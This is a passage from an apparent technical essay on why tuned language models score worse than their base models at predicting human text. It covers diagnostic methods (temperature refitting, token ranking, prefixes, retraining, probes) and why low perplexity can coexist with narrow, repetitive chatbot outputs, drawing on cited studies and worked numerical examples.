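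Fixed capacity also matters. Li and colleagues suggest a system that switches between a predictor and an agent. Such a system could store the base and tuned models side by side and have no loss gap whenever it chose correctly, so the conflict is at most a matter of how much capacity is available. For a single model, the size of the tradeoff depends on how much spare capacity it has. Marek and colleagues trained two copies of a 6-million-parameter model, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000, and then taught both Spanish with a KL penalty on the models' own samples. The first improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The second had little spare capacity and got worse at English with every improvement in Spanish.

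Developers now train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, so a trade-off between new and old skills is plausible for them. It would fit the larger loss gaps of the smaller Qwen3 models. Yet Shenfeld and colleagues found that the trade-off did not improve with size when they repeated supervised tuning on models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Spare capacity may not help much if nothing in the training objective protects the old predictions.

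Li and colleagues' strongest evidence for a lasting conflict is that the gap between the base and RLHF models remained after they trained both further on each collection of text. But the base model started with lower loss and received the same training, so the result doesn't rule out that the RLHF models could catch up under other conditions.

A better test would tune two copies of a base model to the same quality of answers, one with pretraining text in the mix and one without, and compare their loss on held-out writing. Ouyang and colleagues trained nearly such a pair in 2022. People rated the two about equally, which suggests that protecting the old predictions barely lowered the quality of answers. But the researchers compared the models' other abilities using benchmark scores instead of loss.

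## Separating overconfidence and format effects from lost knowledge

A loss gap can have several causes, and the gap alone doesn't show which is responsible. The tuned model may rank the possible next words as well as before but assign too much probability to its top choice. It may treat a magazine story as something a user typed. Or it may have lost information it needs, such as how a parish register is laid out. Adjusting the temperature can correct overconfidence, and a better prompt can correct a mistake about the kind of text, but only further training can restore lost information. A few extra scoring runs on the same documents help distinguish these causes.

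### Refitting the temperature

A temperature T rescales a model's predictions:

q_T(x) = q(x)^(1/T) / Σ q(y)^(1/T)

Values above 1 flatten the distribution and values below 1 sharpen it. The order of the tokens never changes.

Suppose people continue a text with A, B or C with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A perfect predictor has a loss of 1.030 nats. The table compares it with two flawed ones:

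| Predictions for A, B, C | Loss at temperature 1 | Best temperature | Loss at best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect: 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.030 | 1 | 1.030 |
| Sharpened: 0.658, 0.237, 0.105 | 1.092 | 2 | 1.030 |
| Misordered: 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 1.132 | 3.8 | 1.094 |

The sharpened predictions are the squares of the true probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1, so a temperature of 2, which takes square roots and rescales, recovers the true probabilities exactly. In the misordered case, no temperature can put A above B. The best temperature flattens the predictions to 0.329, 0.375 and 0.296, and the resulting loss is hardly better than the 1.099 nats from treating all three tokens as equally likely. Refitting still lowers the loss by 0.038 nats, because a model that ranks the wrong token first has a lower loss when it is less confident. A small improvement from refitting therefore doesn't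 prove that the model's ranking was right.

To measure overconfidence in real models, a tester sets aside some documents as a development set, finds the temperature that gives each model its lowest loss there, and rescores the remaining documents at that temperature. Each model needs its own temperature because the base model may be slightly miscalibrated too. For example, refitting might lower the base model's loss from 2.00 to 1.99 nats per token and the tuned model's from 2.20 to 2.12. The gap falls from 0.20 to 0.13, so overconfidence accounted for 0.07. The main result should still be the gap at temperature 1.

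*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) provides the theory behind this split. It divides a classifier's loss into calibration error, which the best possible remapping of its predictions would remove, and refinement error, which remains because the predictions don't contain enough information about the outcome. It estimates refinement error as the loss after temperature fitting. Rescaling neither adds nor removes information, so any improvement comes from lower calibration error, as *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) notes for predictions with two outcomes. But a temperature may not remove all the calibration error. For example, it can't fix the misordered predictions, which a rule that swapped A and B would repair perfectly. The gap that remains after refitting can therefore overstate how much information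 the tuned model has lost.

In *There Is No Free Loop*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) show how much temperature can affect perplexity. They tried to improve trained models by running some layers twice, using perplexity to choose the layers. For the tuned Qwen3 1.7B, the search found a change that lowered perplexity by 17.1%, mostly by flattening the predictions. Raising the temperature of the unmodified model lowered perplexity by 27.4%, or 0.32 nats per token. With each version at its own best temperature, the modified model's perplexity was 12.2% higher than the original's, and it solved only 59.2% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 68.2% for the original.

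The improvement of 0.32 nats is close to the same model's 0.36-nat loss gap on web pages. However, Sukthanker and Cameron scored reasoning, code and chat answers written by a larger Qwen3 model and did not refit the base version, so the similarity doesn't show that overconfidence explains the gap on human text.

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) used human-written Wikipedia articles, stories from a Reddit forum and solutions to programming problems. It compared tuned versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 2 and Llama 3 with base versions at temperatures from 1 down to 0.8. Instruction tuning raised the loss on human text, as did lowering the base model's temperature, which sharpens its predictions. But a given temperature had a similar effect across model sizes, while the effect of tuning varied, so tuning probably does more than sharpen. Refitting the tuned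 models' temperatures would have shown how much more, but Cao and colleagues didn't try this.

### When one temperature is not enough

A single temperature can correct overconfidence only if the model is overconfident to a similar degree everywhere. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) describes an RLHF model whose confidence in its answers was badly calibrated, but the same temperature, 2.5, largely corrected it on three evaluations. The paper warns that heavier reinforcement learning might distort predictions in ways that a temperature can't fix.

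Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, had less success with a single temperature, which they fitted on answers to instructions and tested on multiple-choice exam questions. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the average difference between confidence and accuracy fell only from 0.298 to 0.270. They then trained an extra layer to choose a temperature for each token, which lowered the difference to 0.125 without changing the model's ranking of tokens. They argue that miscalibration after RLHF varies with the type of token, and that the words containing an answer or fact are a small part of a text, so they have little influence on a shared temperature.

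Both results concern confidence in answers, which *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) distinguishes from the calibration of next-token predictions. A loss gap depends on next-token calibration. A model could be overconfident about exam answers but well calibrated on novels. A temperature fitted on instructions may also be wrong for novels, so the development documents should come from the same sources as the test documents.

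A single temperature also can't fully correct a model that is overconfident in some contexts and underconfident in others. Suppose that in half of all contexts a model sharpens the true probabilities as in the table above, and in the other half it flattens them by taking square roots. Its average loss is 1.069 nats. The best single temperature lowers this to 1.048, while a separate temperature for each half lowers it to the minimum of 1.030. A tester can look for this pattern by fitting separate temperatures for each domain, or for common and rare tokens. The groups should be few and fixed in advance. A method as flexible as Xie and colleagues' extra layer learns from its training text, which makes it harder to tell whether it has adjusted the model's confidence or taught it something.

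### Ranking the next word

A tester can also look only at the order of the probabilities. In the Shannon Game, a model guesses the next token in order of probability until it is right, and the score is the number of wrong guesses. Temperature doesn't affect this score because it doesn't change the order. In the example with A, B and C, the sharpened predictions average 0.7 wrong guesses, the same as the perfect ones, while the misordered predictions average 0.9.

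Li and colleagues used the game to check whether their RLHF models had kept the right order and only distorted the probabilities. They tested Llama 2 on LAMBADA, a collection of narrative passages in which the model has to predict the final word:

| Model | Exact match: base | Exact match: RLHF | Wrong guesses: base | Wrong guesses: RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.41% | 56.70% | 7.62 | 9.99 |
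| Llama 2 70B | 67.60% | 66.47% | 6.18 | 8.64 |

Both RLHF models needed more guesses than their base models, so overconfidence alone can't explain their weaker predictions on these passages. The two sizes seem to have declined in different ways. If an exact match means that the first guess was right, all the wrong guesses come from the other passages, so dividing the average number of wrong guesses per passage by the share of misses gives the average per miss. After RLHF, the 7B model missed more often, but its wrong guesses per miss stayed about the same, at roughly 24 before and 23 after. The 70B model's share of misses hardly changed, but its wrong guesses per miss rose from about 19 to 26.

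That difference could come from a few passages, because extreme ranks can shift the average. In a set of 5,000 passages, one word ranked behind 10,000 wrong guesses would raise the average by 2. Li and colleagues report no medians or confidence intervals, so the 70B model's rise of 2.46 guesses is weaker evidence than the 7B model's loss of almost 12 points in exact matches.

LAMBADA also covers only a small part of what a loss gap measures, because it tests just the final word of each story passage, which depends on a long context. The result doesn't show how well the models rank punctuation, the first word of a paragraph or the next term in a scientific paper. The dataset has been public since 2016, so weaker recall of its passages could contribute to the result. A shift in a model's predictions toward a different kind of text would also change how it ranks words, even if the model retained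 what it had learned about stories.

The test is easy to extend because a program that computes the loss already has every token's probability. For each domain, the tester can report how often the actual token ranked first, how often it ranked in the top ten, and its median rank. However, these figures miss errors in the probabilities that don't change the ranking. A model that is overconfident about plots and underconfident about dates may rank tokens perfectly in every context and still have a higher loss than a well-calibrated model with the same rankings.

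### Changing the format and the prefix

A tuned model may not identify its input as an ordinary document. If so, its loss should fall when the input makes the document type clearer. The simplest check is to score the same documents in each format described earlier, such as raw text, a chat template or an instruction to continue the document.

A chat template can help or hurt a tuned model's performance. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions, first without and then with a chat template. Tuning raised calibration error by 13.1% on average, and adding the template raised it by another 2.74%. These figures are for answers to questions, so the template might still improve predictions of prose. Measuring the tuned model's loss with and without the template would also separate the template's effect from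 that of the changed parameters.

Format and temperature can account for some of the same loss. Suppose the gap is 0.20 nats per token on raw text and 0.12 when each model gets its best format, and refitting the temperatures reduces these to 0.13 and 0.08. Using the best formats removes 0.08 nats before refitting but only 0.05 after it. Neither figure is the true share of the format, so it is best to report all four gaps.

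A longer prefix tests recognition without any special format. The tester chooses a fixed passage in each document, say tokens 1,001 to 1,200, and varies how much human-written text comes before it. Because the scored tokens stay the same, a change in the gap can't come from easier or harder text. Averaging the gap by position lacks this advantage. Here is an invented result for magazine stories, in nats per token:

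| Text before the passage | Base loss | Tuned loss | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.60 | 3.10 | 0.50 |
| 200 tokens from another story | 2.45 | 2.75 | 0.30 |
| The preceding 200 tokens of the same story | 2.25 | 2.50 | 0.25 |
| The preceding 1,000 tokens of the same story | 2.10 | 2.30 | 0.20 |

The unrelated story can't supply the scored story's names or plot. It mainly indicates what kind of text to expect, and this alone closes 0.20 nats of the gap. The scored story's own text closes a little more, perhaps because it improves recognition or because the tuned model benefits more from being given details that the base model can guess. Even with a long prefix, a gap of 0.20 nats remains, and failure to recognise the document probably doesn't explain it. Documents should be mixed only for diagnosis and kept separate in the main measurement.

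Existing results suggest that a short human prefix doesn't close the gap. Cao and colleagues gave their models 128 tokens of each human-written text before scoring the continuation, and the tuned models still had higher losses. Slow recognition of the kind of text can also explain only a limited part of the gap in long texts. If the tuned Qwen3 14B lost an extra nat on each of the first 50 tokens before it identified the kind of text, this would add only 0.024 nats per token over a 2,048-token window, compared with its gap of 0.21 on web pages.

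### Retraining the tuned model

If the gap remains after adjusting the temperature and providing a clear context, the tuned model may have lost information, or it may still contain the information but no longer use it for its predictions. Li and colleagues conclude that recovering the old ability is at least not trivial, because their RLHF models still lagged after further training on the test collections. They leave open the possibility that the information is "simply unused in the output layers".

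The tuned models' failure to catch up with the base models is weak evidence of lost knowledge, because the base models started ahead. Catching up would have been ambiguous too, because the tuned models might have relearned lost knowledge from the scientific papers they were trained on instead of regaining access to knowledge they still had.

The speed of recovery is more informative than the final gap. If a tuned model returns to its parent's original loss after retraining on a few million tokens, most of what it learned from trillions of tokens in pretraining must have survived. To reduce the role of new learning, a tester can retrain the model on one kind of text and test it on another. Training on recent news can restore a model's ability to continue documents, but it won't teach the details of 19th-century novels. If the gap on the novels also closes, the model probably retained that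 knowledge through tuning.

Researcher Jack Morris tried to reverse the tuning of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and get close to the original base model, which OpenAI has kept private (VentureBeat, *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b*). According to the model card for *gpt-oss-20b-base*, he trained the equivalent of 0.3% of the parameters, in three layers, for 1,500 steps of 16 web text samples each. The resulting model can generate arbitrary text. So few samples can't have taught it much about the world, which suggests that its ability to write documents had survived tuning. But a model can write plausible documents without recovering the original probabilities. Measuring how much of the loss gap the training closed would require the private base model.

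### Information that a model represents but doesn't use

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) directly tested whether tuned models contain information that their answers don't reflect. Laubrock asked the base and tuned versions of six open models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, whether German chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries came from a human or an AI. Laubrock took each answer from the probabilities of the two possible answer words, then used a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, to measure whether the model contained the information needed to answer correctly.

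The measure for both was d′, which is 0 at chance and negative if the texts are in the wrong order. A value of 1 means that a random AI text gets a higher AI score than a random human text about 76% of the time. The probes' median d′ was 1.35 on chat messages, 2.66 on newspaper articles and 3.70 on textbook summaries. For the models' own answers, d′ was often near zero or negative, and tuning lowered it by 0.34 on average (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56). Overconfidence can't explain this decline, because d′ depends only on the order of the texts. The tuned models were usually more confident too, giving more extreme answers.

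Laubrock then located the change by copying internal states between the base and instruction-tuned versions of two models, OLMo 2 and Apertus. Halfway through the network, swapping the states at the words of the text did not affect the answers, but swapping those at the question and answer cue after the text transferred the whole difference between the versions' answers. Tuning had mainly changed how these models turned what they represented into an answer, though in the lower layers of Apertus the states for the text also mattered.

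Tuning can improve this step too. When the models judged negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", probes separated true from false perfectly in every base model. The Apertus base model's answers had a d′ of −0.88, and instruction tuning raised it to 4.54, the highest possible value on the test. Laubrock also added about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the tuning data for OLMo 2. This raised d′ on unseen news from −0.30 to 4.28, while probes showed little change in how the model represented the texts. The same training lowered d′ on chat messages to −0.58, because the signs of AI writing in news were misleading in chat.

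These results make it plausible that a tuned model with a large loss gap still contains much of what it needs to predict human-written text, but prompting may not be enough to bring it out. In all five of Laubrock's comparisons, the tuned models were worse than their base models at judging authorship, even with 16 labelled examples in the prompt.

However, this evidence is indirect, because judging a finished text is a different task from predicting its next token. In Laubrock's prompts, the text and the answer had separate positions, whereas a model reading a novel makes a prediction at every word. A successful probe also doesn't prove that the model could use the information. Classifiers based on simple word counts did as well as the probes or better, so the probes may have relied largely on vocabulary. At the position where the answer forms, probes became less accurate after tuning in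 four of the six model families, at least on some texts, so some useful information had become harder to extract there.

A tester could apply the same idea to loss by freezing both models and refitting only their output layers on development documents. If the gap on new documents then closes, the tuned model's last internal states still contained the information. A tester could also combine the tuned model's lower layers with the base model's upper layers. Laubrock did this without further training, and the hybrids still predicted text well, with perplexities between 6.0 and 9.4. If a hybrid's loss were close to the base model's, that would indicate that most of the damage is in the tuned model's upper layers. The reverse combination is a useful check, because some hybrids judged authorship better or worse than both of their source models.

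The table gives the most likely diagnosis for each pattern of results. A real loss gap may show several of them at once.

| Pattern of results | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|
| The gap closes when each model gets its best temperature, and the tuned model ranks tokens as well as the base model | Overconfidence |
| One temperature helps little, separate temperatures for a few groups help a lot, and ranking is intact | Confidence that is too high in some contexts and too low in others |
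| The gap shrinks in another format, or after a prefix from a different document of the same kind | Failure to recognise the kind of text |
| The gap shrinks only after a long prefix from the same document | Weaker knowledge of details that the prefix supplies, or slow recognition |
| Ranking is worse in every format, but refitting the output layer or briefly training on unrelated text closes the gap | Information still present but unused |
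| Ranking is worse, and the gap closes only after long training on similar text | Probably lost knowledge that the model has relearned |
| The gap survives all of these tests | Probably lost knowledge, unless the retraining was too short or unsuitable |

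## Why low perplexity can accompany a narrow range of outputs

A tuned model can predict human writing almost as well as the model it was tuned from and still give nearly the same answer every time someone repeats a request. Held-out perplexity can't rule this out, because it measures a model's predictions after human-written text, and a chatbot writing an answer is mostly continuing text it generated itself.

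### After a person's words and after the model's own

In a perplexity test, the model predicts each word from the human-written text before it. Suppose a tuned model begins 98% of its letters with "I hope this message finds you well", and the test letter begins "The roof is leaking again". The model's loss on "The" is high. The scoring software then adds "The" to the context, regardless of the probability the model gave it, and the model predicts the next word. A few words later, the context looks like a complaint to a landlord, and the model may predict the rest of the letter as well as the base model does.

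When the model writes a letter, it samples each word from its own predictions and adds it to the context for the next. It starts 98 of 100 letters with the stock greeting and continues in whatever style usually follows it. Its strong preference for this greeting raised the loss on one word of the test letter, but it affects almost every letter the model writes.

The two directions of KL divergence correspond to these two situations. If p is human writing and q is the model, a held-out test depends on KL(p‖q), while KL(q‖p) averages over what the model writes. Suppose people choose evenly among 100 openings for a letter:

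| Model | KL(p‖q), in nats | KL(q‖p), in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Always uses the same one of the 100 openings | Infinite | 4.6 |
| Uses all 100 evenly half of the time, and nonsense the other half | 0.69 | Infinite |

A held-out test strongly favours a model that writes nonsense half of the time but gives every human opening a reasonable probability. It penalises a model whose letters all begin in a human way but which gives no probability to 99 of the openings that people use.

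*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) illustrates a similar difference by fitting a single bell curve to data with several clusters. Minimizing KL(p‖q) produced a curve that covered all the data but gave a lot of probability to the empty space between clusters. Minimizing either of two other measures of distance produced a curve that fitted one cluster well and gave little probability to the rest.

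A tuned model can pass a held-out test while keeping only a small share of the original model's variety, though it fails badly if it can give only one answer.

### The mixture argument

Theis and colleagues present an argument about image models that they credit to van den Oord and Dambre. They combine a good model with a bad one, such as a generator of random noise, and use the bad one 99% of the time. Almost every sample is noise, yet the combination scores almost as well on real images as the good model alone.

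The argument works equally well for text if a stock answer takes the place of the noise. Before writing anything, the model chooses to follow the base distribution with a probability of 1% and to give the stock answer with a probability of 99%. If s is the distribution that always produces the stock answer, the probability of a whole document is

q_mixed(document) = 0.01 × q_base(document) + 0.99 × s(document)

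The second term can't be negative, so the total is at least 0.01 × q_base(document). Taking negative logarithms gives

loss of mixture on the document ≤ loss of base model on the document + log 100

Suppose a model gives a stock answer 99% of the time and otherwise samples from the original model. Its total loss on a document of any length is at most log 100, or 4.6 nats, higher than the original model's. Over 1,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0046 nats per token, which raises perplexity by at most 0.46%. This rise is easy to miss, since two published measurements of the same tuned Qwen3 model on C4 differed by about 0.02 nats per token, four times as much.

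The table gives the largest possible rise for other shares:

| Share of samples from the base distribution | Added loss per document | Rise in perplexity over 1,000 tokens | Rise over 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 nats | 0.23% | 4.7% |
| 1% | 4.6 nats | 0.46% | 9.6% |
| 0.1% | 6.9 nats | 0.69% | 15% |
| One in a million | 13.8 nats | 1.4% | 32% |

Even a model that leaves its stock answer only once in a million samples would predict long documents nearly as well as its parent.

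Language models predict one token at a time, so it helps to follow the mixture through a text. After a context x, the weight on the base distribution is

weight on base = 1 / (1 + 99 × s(x) / q_base(x))

The weight on the base distribution starts at 1%. If the first word of a human document differs from the first word of the stock answer, s(x) falls to zero and the weight jumps to 100%. The whole 4.6 nats of extra loss falls on that word. The weight shifts more gradually if the stock answer is replaced by something less rigid, such as a chatty style that allows many wordings. If each human word is twice as probable under the base distribution as in the chatty style, the weight on the base distribution reaches 56% after 7 words and 99.4% after 14.

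When the model generates text, the weight instead shifts further toward the stock answer, because the model usually draws that answer's first word. If that word has a probability of 0.001 under the base distribution, the base distribution's weight falls from 1% to about 0.001%.

The two directions of KL divergence are very different for this mixture. Suppose the stock answer has 200 tokens and the base model's loss on it is 1 nat per token. The divergence is then 4.6 nats per document when averaged over the base model's texts, and about 198 nats when averaged over the mixture's own texts.

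Samples can also make a model look better than it is. Theis and colleagues replace the noise with copies of training images, so that 99% of the samples look perfect while the score on new data worsens by the same small amount. They conclude that sample quality and the score on new data are largely independent. So reading a chatbot's fluent answers can't replace a perplexity test either.

### What the argument assumes

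The mixture proves that a model can have a small loss gap and almost no variety in its outputs, so a tester who finds a small gap still has to measure variety separately. The mixture does not describe existing chatbots, because it has to contain an undamaged copy of the base distribution, and their measured loss gaps are far too large for that.

The model must also choose between the two distributions once per document. If it mixed them at every token, with 1% weight on the base distribution and 99% on the stock one, it could lose up to 4.6 nats per token, which would make its perplexity up to 100 times the base model's.

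The added loss is fixed at 4.6 nats, so it raises perplexity more on short documents than on long ones. On a ten-word message, it could raise perplexity by more than half. The loss occurs at the beginning of the document, so a test that supplies the first few hundred words and scores only the rest will miss it.

A single stock answer is an extreme case, but a stock manner is realistic because a chat template can trigger it. The template's markers surround almost every conversation in the tuning data and hardly ever appear in novels or newspapers. Suppose a model initially gives equal weight to the base distribution and the chat manner, and the template is a million times more probable under the chat manner than under the base distribution. On a raw document, the model's total log loss is at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, higher than that of the base distribution. After the template, the weight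 on the base distribution falls to about one in a million. This model would pass almost any test on raw text and still give every user a narrow range of answers.

Some evidence suggests that real models work partly like this. When Marek and colleagues gave the tuned Llama 3.2 1B only a start-of-text token, it wrote varied documents. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) prompted five instruction-tuned models both with their chat templates and with the task description alone. They used nucleus sampling, which here draws only from the most probable tokens that together reach 90% of the probability.

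For stories and common-sense questions, the researchers drew 10 responses to each of 512 prompts and measured how far apart the responses were in meaning. They calculated the distances from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model assigns to each text, and a distance of 0 means identical. On one set of short stories, the average distance for Qwen2.5 7B was 0.18 with the template and 0.37 without it. For Llama 3 8B, it was 0.19 and 0.38. For news, travel and books, they drew 1,024 responses and measured how evenly these were spread over topics, places or titles. In one test, requests for random news overwhelmingly produced science stories with the template, but also produced sports, health and politics without it. Across all five models and nine tasks, responses were more varied without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons.

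Replacing the template's special tokens with meaningless ones restored little of the variety, and keeping only the plain words "user" and "assistant" also restored little. Any sign of a conversation seems to make the model write in its narrower manner. Yun and colleagues also found that the template lowered the entropy of the model's predictions early in the answer, which is where a model with a mixture of manners would settle on one.

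Tuned models were compared only with themselves, so the results don't establish how much variety tuning removed. A plain prompt may also produce more responses that ignore the request, and those would count as variety.

### How confident tuned models are in their own text

Li and colleagues tested Llama 2 models on predicting human text and the models' own samples. When the RLHF model continued its own text, its most probable token had an average probability of nearly 0.9. For the base model, the average was well below 0.7 on both kinds of text. Nucleus sampling made the samples easier to predict by removing unlikely words, but it did this for both models.

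Li and colleagues also counted the tokens to which each model gave a probability above one in 100 million. The RLHF model had slightly more of these than the base model on human text, and far fewer on its own text. Because the threshold is so low, the count mostly describes very unlikely tokens, so it is consistent with the evidence that tuned models can be overconfident about likely ones. The count shows that the extreme narrowness depends on whether a human or the model wrote the preceding text.

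They then measured repetition between answers by drawing 100 answers from each model for each of 80 prompts. With both models at a sampling setting of 90%, 81% of the four-token sequences in the 70B base model's answers were unique, compared with 44% for the RLHF model. To make the comparison fairer, they lowered the base model's setting to 70%, which reduced its share of unique sequences to 49%.

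Even then, the RLHF model reused long phrases much more often than the base model. On average, the most common ten-token sequence for a prompt appeared in 60% of the RLHF model's answers, almost twice the base model's share. About a quarter of the RLHF model's answers shared a sequence of 25 tokens, roughly the length of a sentence.

Li and colleagues aligned the answers to each prompt with software that biologists use to compare DNA sequences. The RLHF answers overlapped throughout, but most at the beginning and end. Answers to a question about the differences between Python and JavaScript shared several long phrases, word for word and in the same order, with more varied text in between. Li and colleagues call these phrases anchor spans and suggest that they work as an outline. The base model's answers had no such structure. A count of distinct words or short phrases can therefore be high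 even when the answers follow the same outline.

### Counting the branches

Entropy can turn this confidence into a measure of how many ways an answer could continue. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, define the branching factor of a model's answers to a prompt as

B = exp(H / N)

H is the entropy of whole answers in nats, and N is their length in tokens. A tree where every point splits into B equally likely branches has B^N complete paths after N steps. B is therefore the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same uncertainty as the model's real predictions.

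B is defined similarly to perplexity. For long answers, Yang and colleagues estimate it from the average negative log probability of the model's own samples, so it is essentially the model's perplexity on its own output. For short answers, they calculate the entropy at every step, because the average negative log probability can differ noticeably from the entropy when there are few tokens.

Researchers drew 50 answers per prompt from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, on tasks that included exam questions, news and stories. Tuning reduced the branching factor, the equivalent number of equally likely next tokens, by a factor of 2 to 5 overall. At the beginning of an answer, it could fall from about 12 to 1.2. If those values held for ten tokens, the base model would have the equivalent of about 62 billion equally likely openings, and the tuned model about 6.

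The tuned models received their chat templates and the base models did not, so the fall combines the effects of tuning and format. The fall also depends on the task and the sampling. On science exam questions with worked examples and a temperature of 0.6, the factor fell from 1.31 for the Llama 3 70B base model to 1.28 for its tuned version.

The branching factor usually falls as an answer gets longer, in base models too. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of the context with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor rose sharply, then generally fell again as the model added its own words. This supports the idea that text from outside the model, such as the human words in a perplexity test, temporarily broadens its predictions. But random tokens are much stranger than human prose, so Li and colleagues' measurements on real text are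 more relevant evidence.

In another experiment, Yang and colleagues produced the narrow manner in a base model. They let Llama 3 70B write answers, but a small tuned model supplied one word whenever Llama's most probable token had a low probability. Most of these substitutions came early, and the branching factor dropped quickly. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) used examples and hints to make base models write answers about as similar to a tuned model's answers as the tuned model's answers were to each other. The chat manner therefore seems to exist in base models already, which makes the mixture a reasonable first picture of what tuning does.

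The branching factor also doesn't measure how much outputs differ in meaning. A model that chooses evenly between "big" and "large" and then continues identically has a factor of 2 at that step, though both answers mean the same thing. If another model writes one word 99% of the time and a word that leads to a completely different story the other 1%, its factor at that step is close to 1. Yang and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the branching factor and the share of distinct phrases in samples.

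### Which stage narrows outputs

Early discussions blamed RLHF for narrow outputs, partly because people wrongly assumed that OpenAI had used it to train text-davinci-002, which very often chose 97 when asked for a random number. OpenAI had used supervised training on highly rated samples. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a blog post from the AI safety company Conjecture, compared this model with text-davinci-003, which did have RLHF, and found that the newer model did not settle on 97. On other prompts, there was no clear difference between the base and tuned models.

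The post covers only a few prompts and mostly looks at the probabilities of a single next token. A commenter objected that such a test can miss similarities between whole samples. In one well-known case, an RLHF model's stories all ended in a wedding party. The model might have had many likely options for each word and still reached the same ending. The commenter also found text-davinci-003's poems much more alike than those of the supervised model. The post is therefore good evidence that supervised training can narrow outputs, but weak evidence that RLHF doesn't.

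In theory, we should expect RLHF to narrow a model's range of outputs. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that this problem arises even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. Suppose people prefer coffee to tea by 70% to 30%, and the base model suggests coffee 90% of the time. At the optimum of the usual RLHF objective with β = 1, the two odds multiply to give 9 × 7/3 = 21, so the tuned model suggests coffee 95% of the time, which is more one-sided than either the base model or the people. With β = 0.1, the figure exceeds 99.99%.

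Models with a published checkpoint from each stage allow a more direct test. Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor of OLMo 2 on story writing. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, Instruct answers directly, and RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and compared the meanings of the final answers with embeddings. The changes for Olmo 3 are in percentage points of the base model's variety:

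| Model | Measure | Instruction tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning on checkable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | Branching factor | −42.3% | −20.5% | Not measured |
| OLMo 2 13B | Branching factor | −14.9% | −25.6% | Not measured |
| Olmo 3 Think | Variety of meaning | −62 | −4 | +4 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | Variety of meaning | −38 | −23 | −5 |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | Variety of meaning | None | None | −7 |

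Instruction tuning reduced variety more than any other training stage in every instruction-tuned model except OLMo 2 13B. That comparison used only 11 story prompts, so the difference between the two sizes of OLMo 2 may not mean much. Yang and colleagues also found the largest drop at this stage in different checkpoints, where the branching factor fell from 4.05 to 2.35 after instruction tuning and to 2.17 after either DPO or RLHF.

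The training data seems to matter more than the training stage. Think's instruction tuning used about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by only two other models. Instruct started from the resulting, less varied checkpoint and trained on examples from a wider range of sources. This restored about 40% of the lost variety, which left more for DPO to remove. Karouzos and colleagues didn't change one property of the data at a time, so they can't say whether the number of source models, the subjects or the style made the difference.

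RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's variety, which is strong evidence that this kind of reinforcement learning doesn't narrow all outputs, though it can still narrow outputs on the tasks it rewards. On a set of school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning reduced Instruct's variety by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's. RL-Zero also learned less of what people want from a chatbot. Judges preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time, while they preferred those of Think and Instruct more than 97% of the time.

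Karouzos and colleagues also made Think answer without reasoning by giving it an empty reasoning section. This lowered accuracy on difficult tasks but didn't restore the variety. Their conclusion that a change of format can't undo the narrowing is too broad, since Yun and colleagues recovered variety by removing the chat template. Emptying the reasoning section leaves that template in place, so it tests a different part of the format.

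### Better answers or fewer possibilities

Less variety isn't always a loss, because some of the outputs that disappear were unhelpful. For example, a base model may answer a question with a list of more questions or a block of computer code. Lake and colleagues argue that quality control explains much of the apparent narrowing, and that tuned models combine several views in one longer answer.

In one study, Llama 2 7B and its chat version each answered 434 controversial questions five times. The average overlap in word stems between two answers rose from 0.17 to 0.36 after tuning. But the average length also rose from 37 words to 412, and the average helpfulness rating from 2.2 to 4.8 out of 5. The base model mostly answered yes or no, while the chat model usually presented both sides, and did so more consistently. Content that appeared only in the base model's answers to open-ended questions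 was usually of low quality.

Longer answers share more common words, which could inflate the overlap, but length can't be the whole explanation because GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers had an overlap of 0.45 at only 98 words. Another language model, GPT-4, rated the helpfulness and classified the views, so the result depends partly on its judgment.

One balanced answer may be better than five one-sided ones for a user who wants information, but it is worse for predicting what people write. If 60% of people answer yes and 40% answer no, a model that always explains both sides describes the debate well but doesn't answer the way any of those people did.

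Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects by comparing variety among all answers with variety among correct answers only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the decline remained among the correct answers. On a set of short programming problems, only 38% remained, so most of that decline came from removing mistakes. On stories, which have no correct answer, both Think and Instruct narrowed considerably. Measured by meaning, 16 stories from the base model were as varied as 6.9 completely different ones, while 16 from a tuned model were as varied as about 2.6.

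The stories became more similar in meaning even as their vocabulary became more varied. The score for lexical variety rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while the score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

### A trade-off measured on the wrong text

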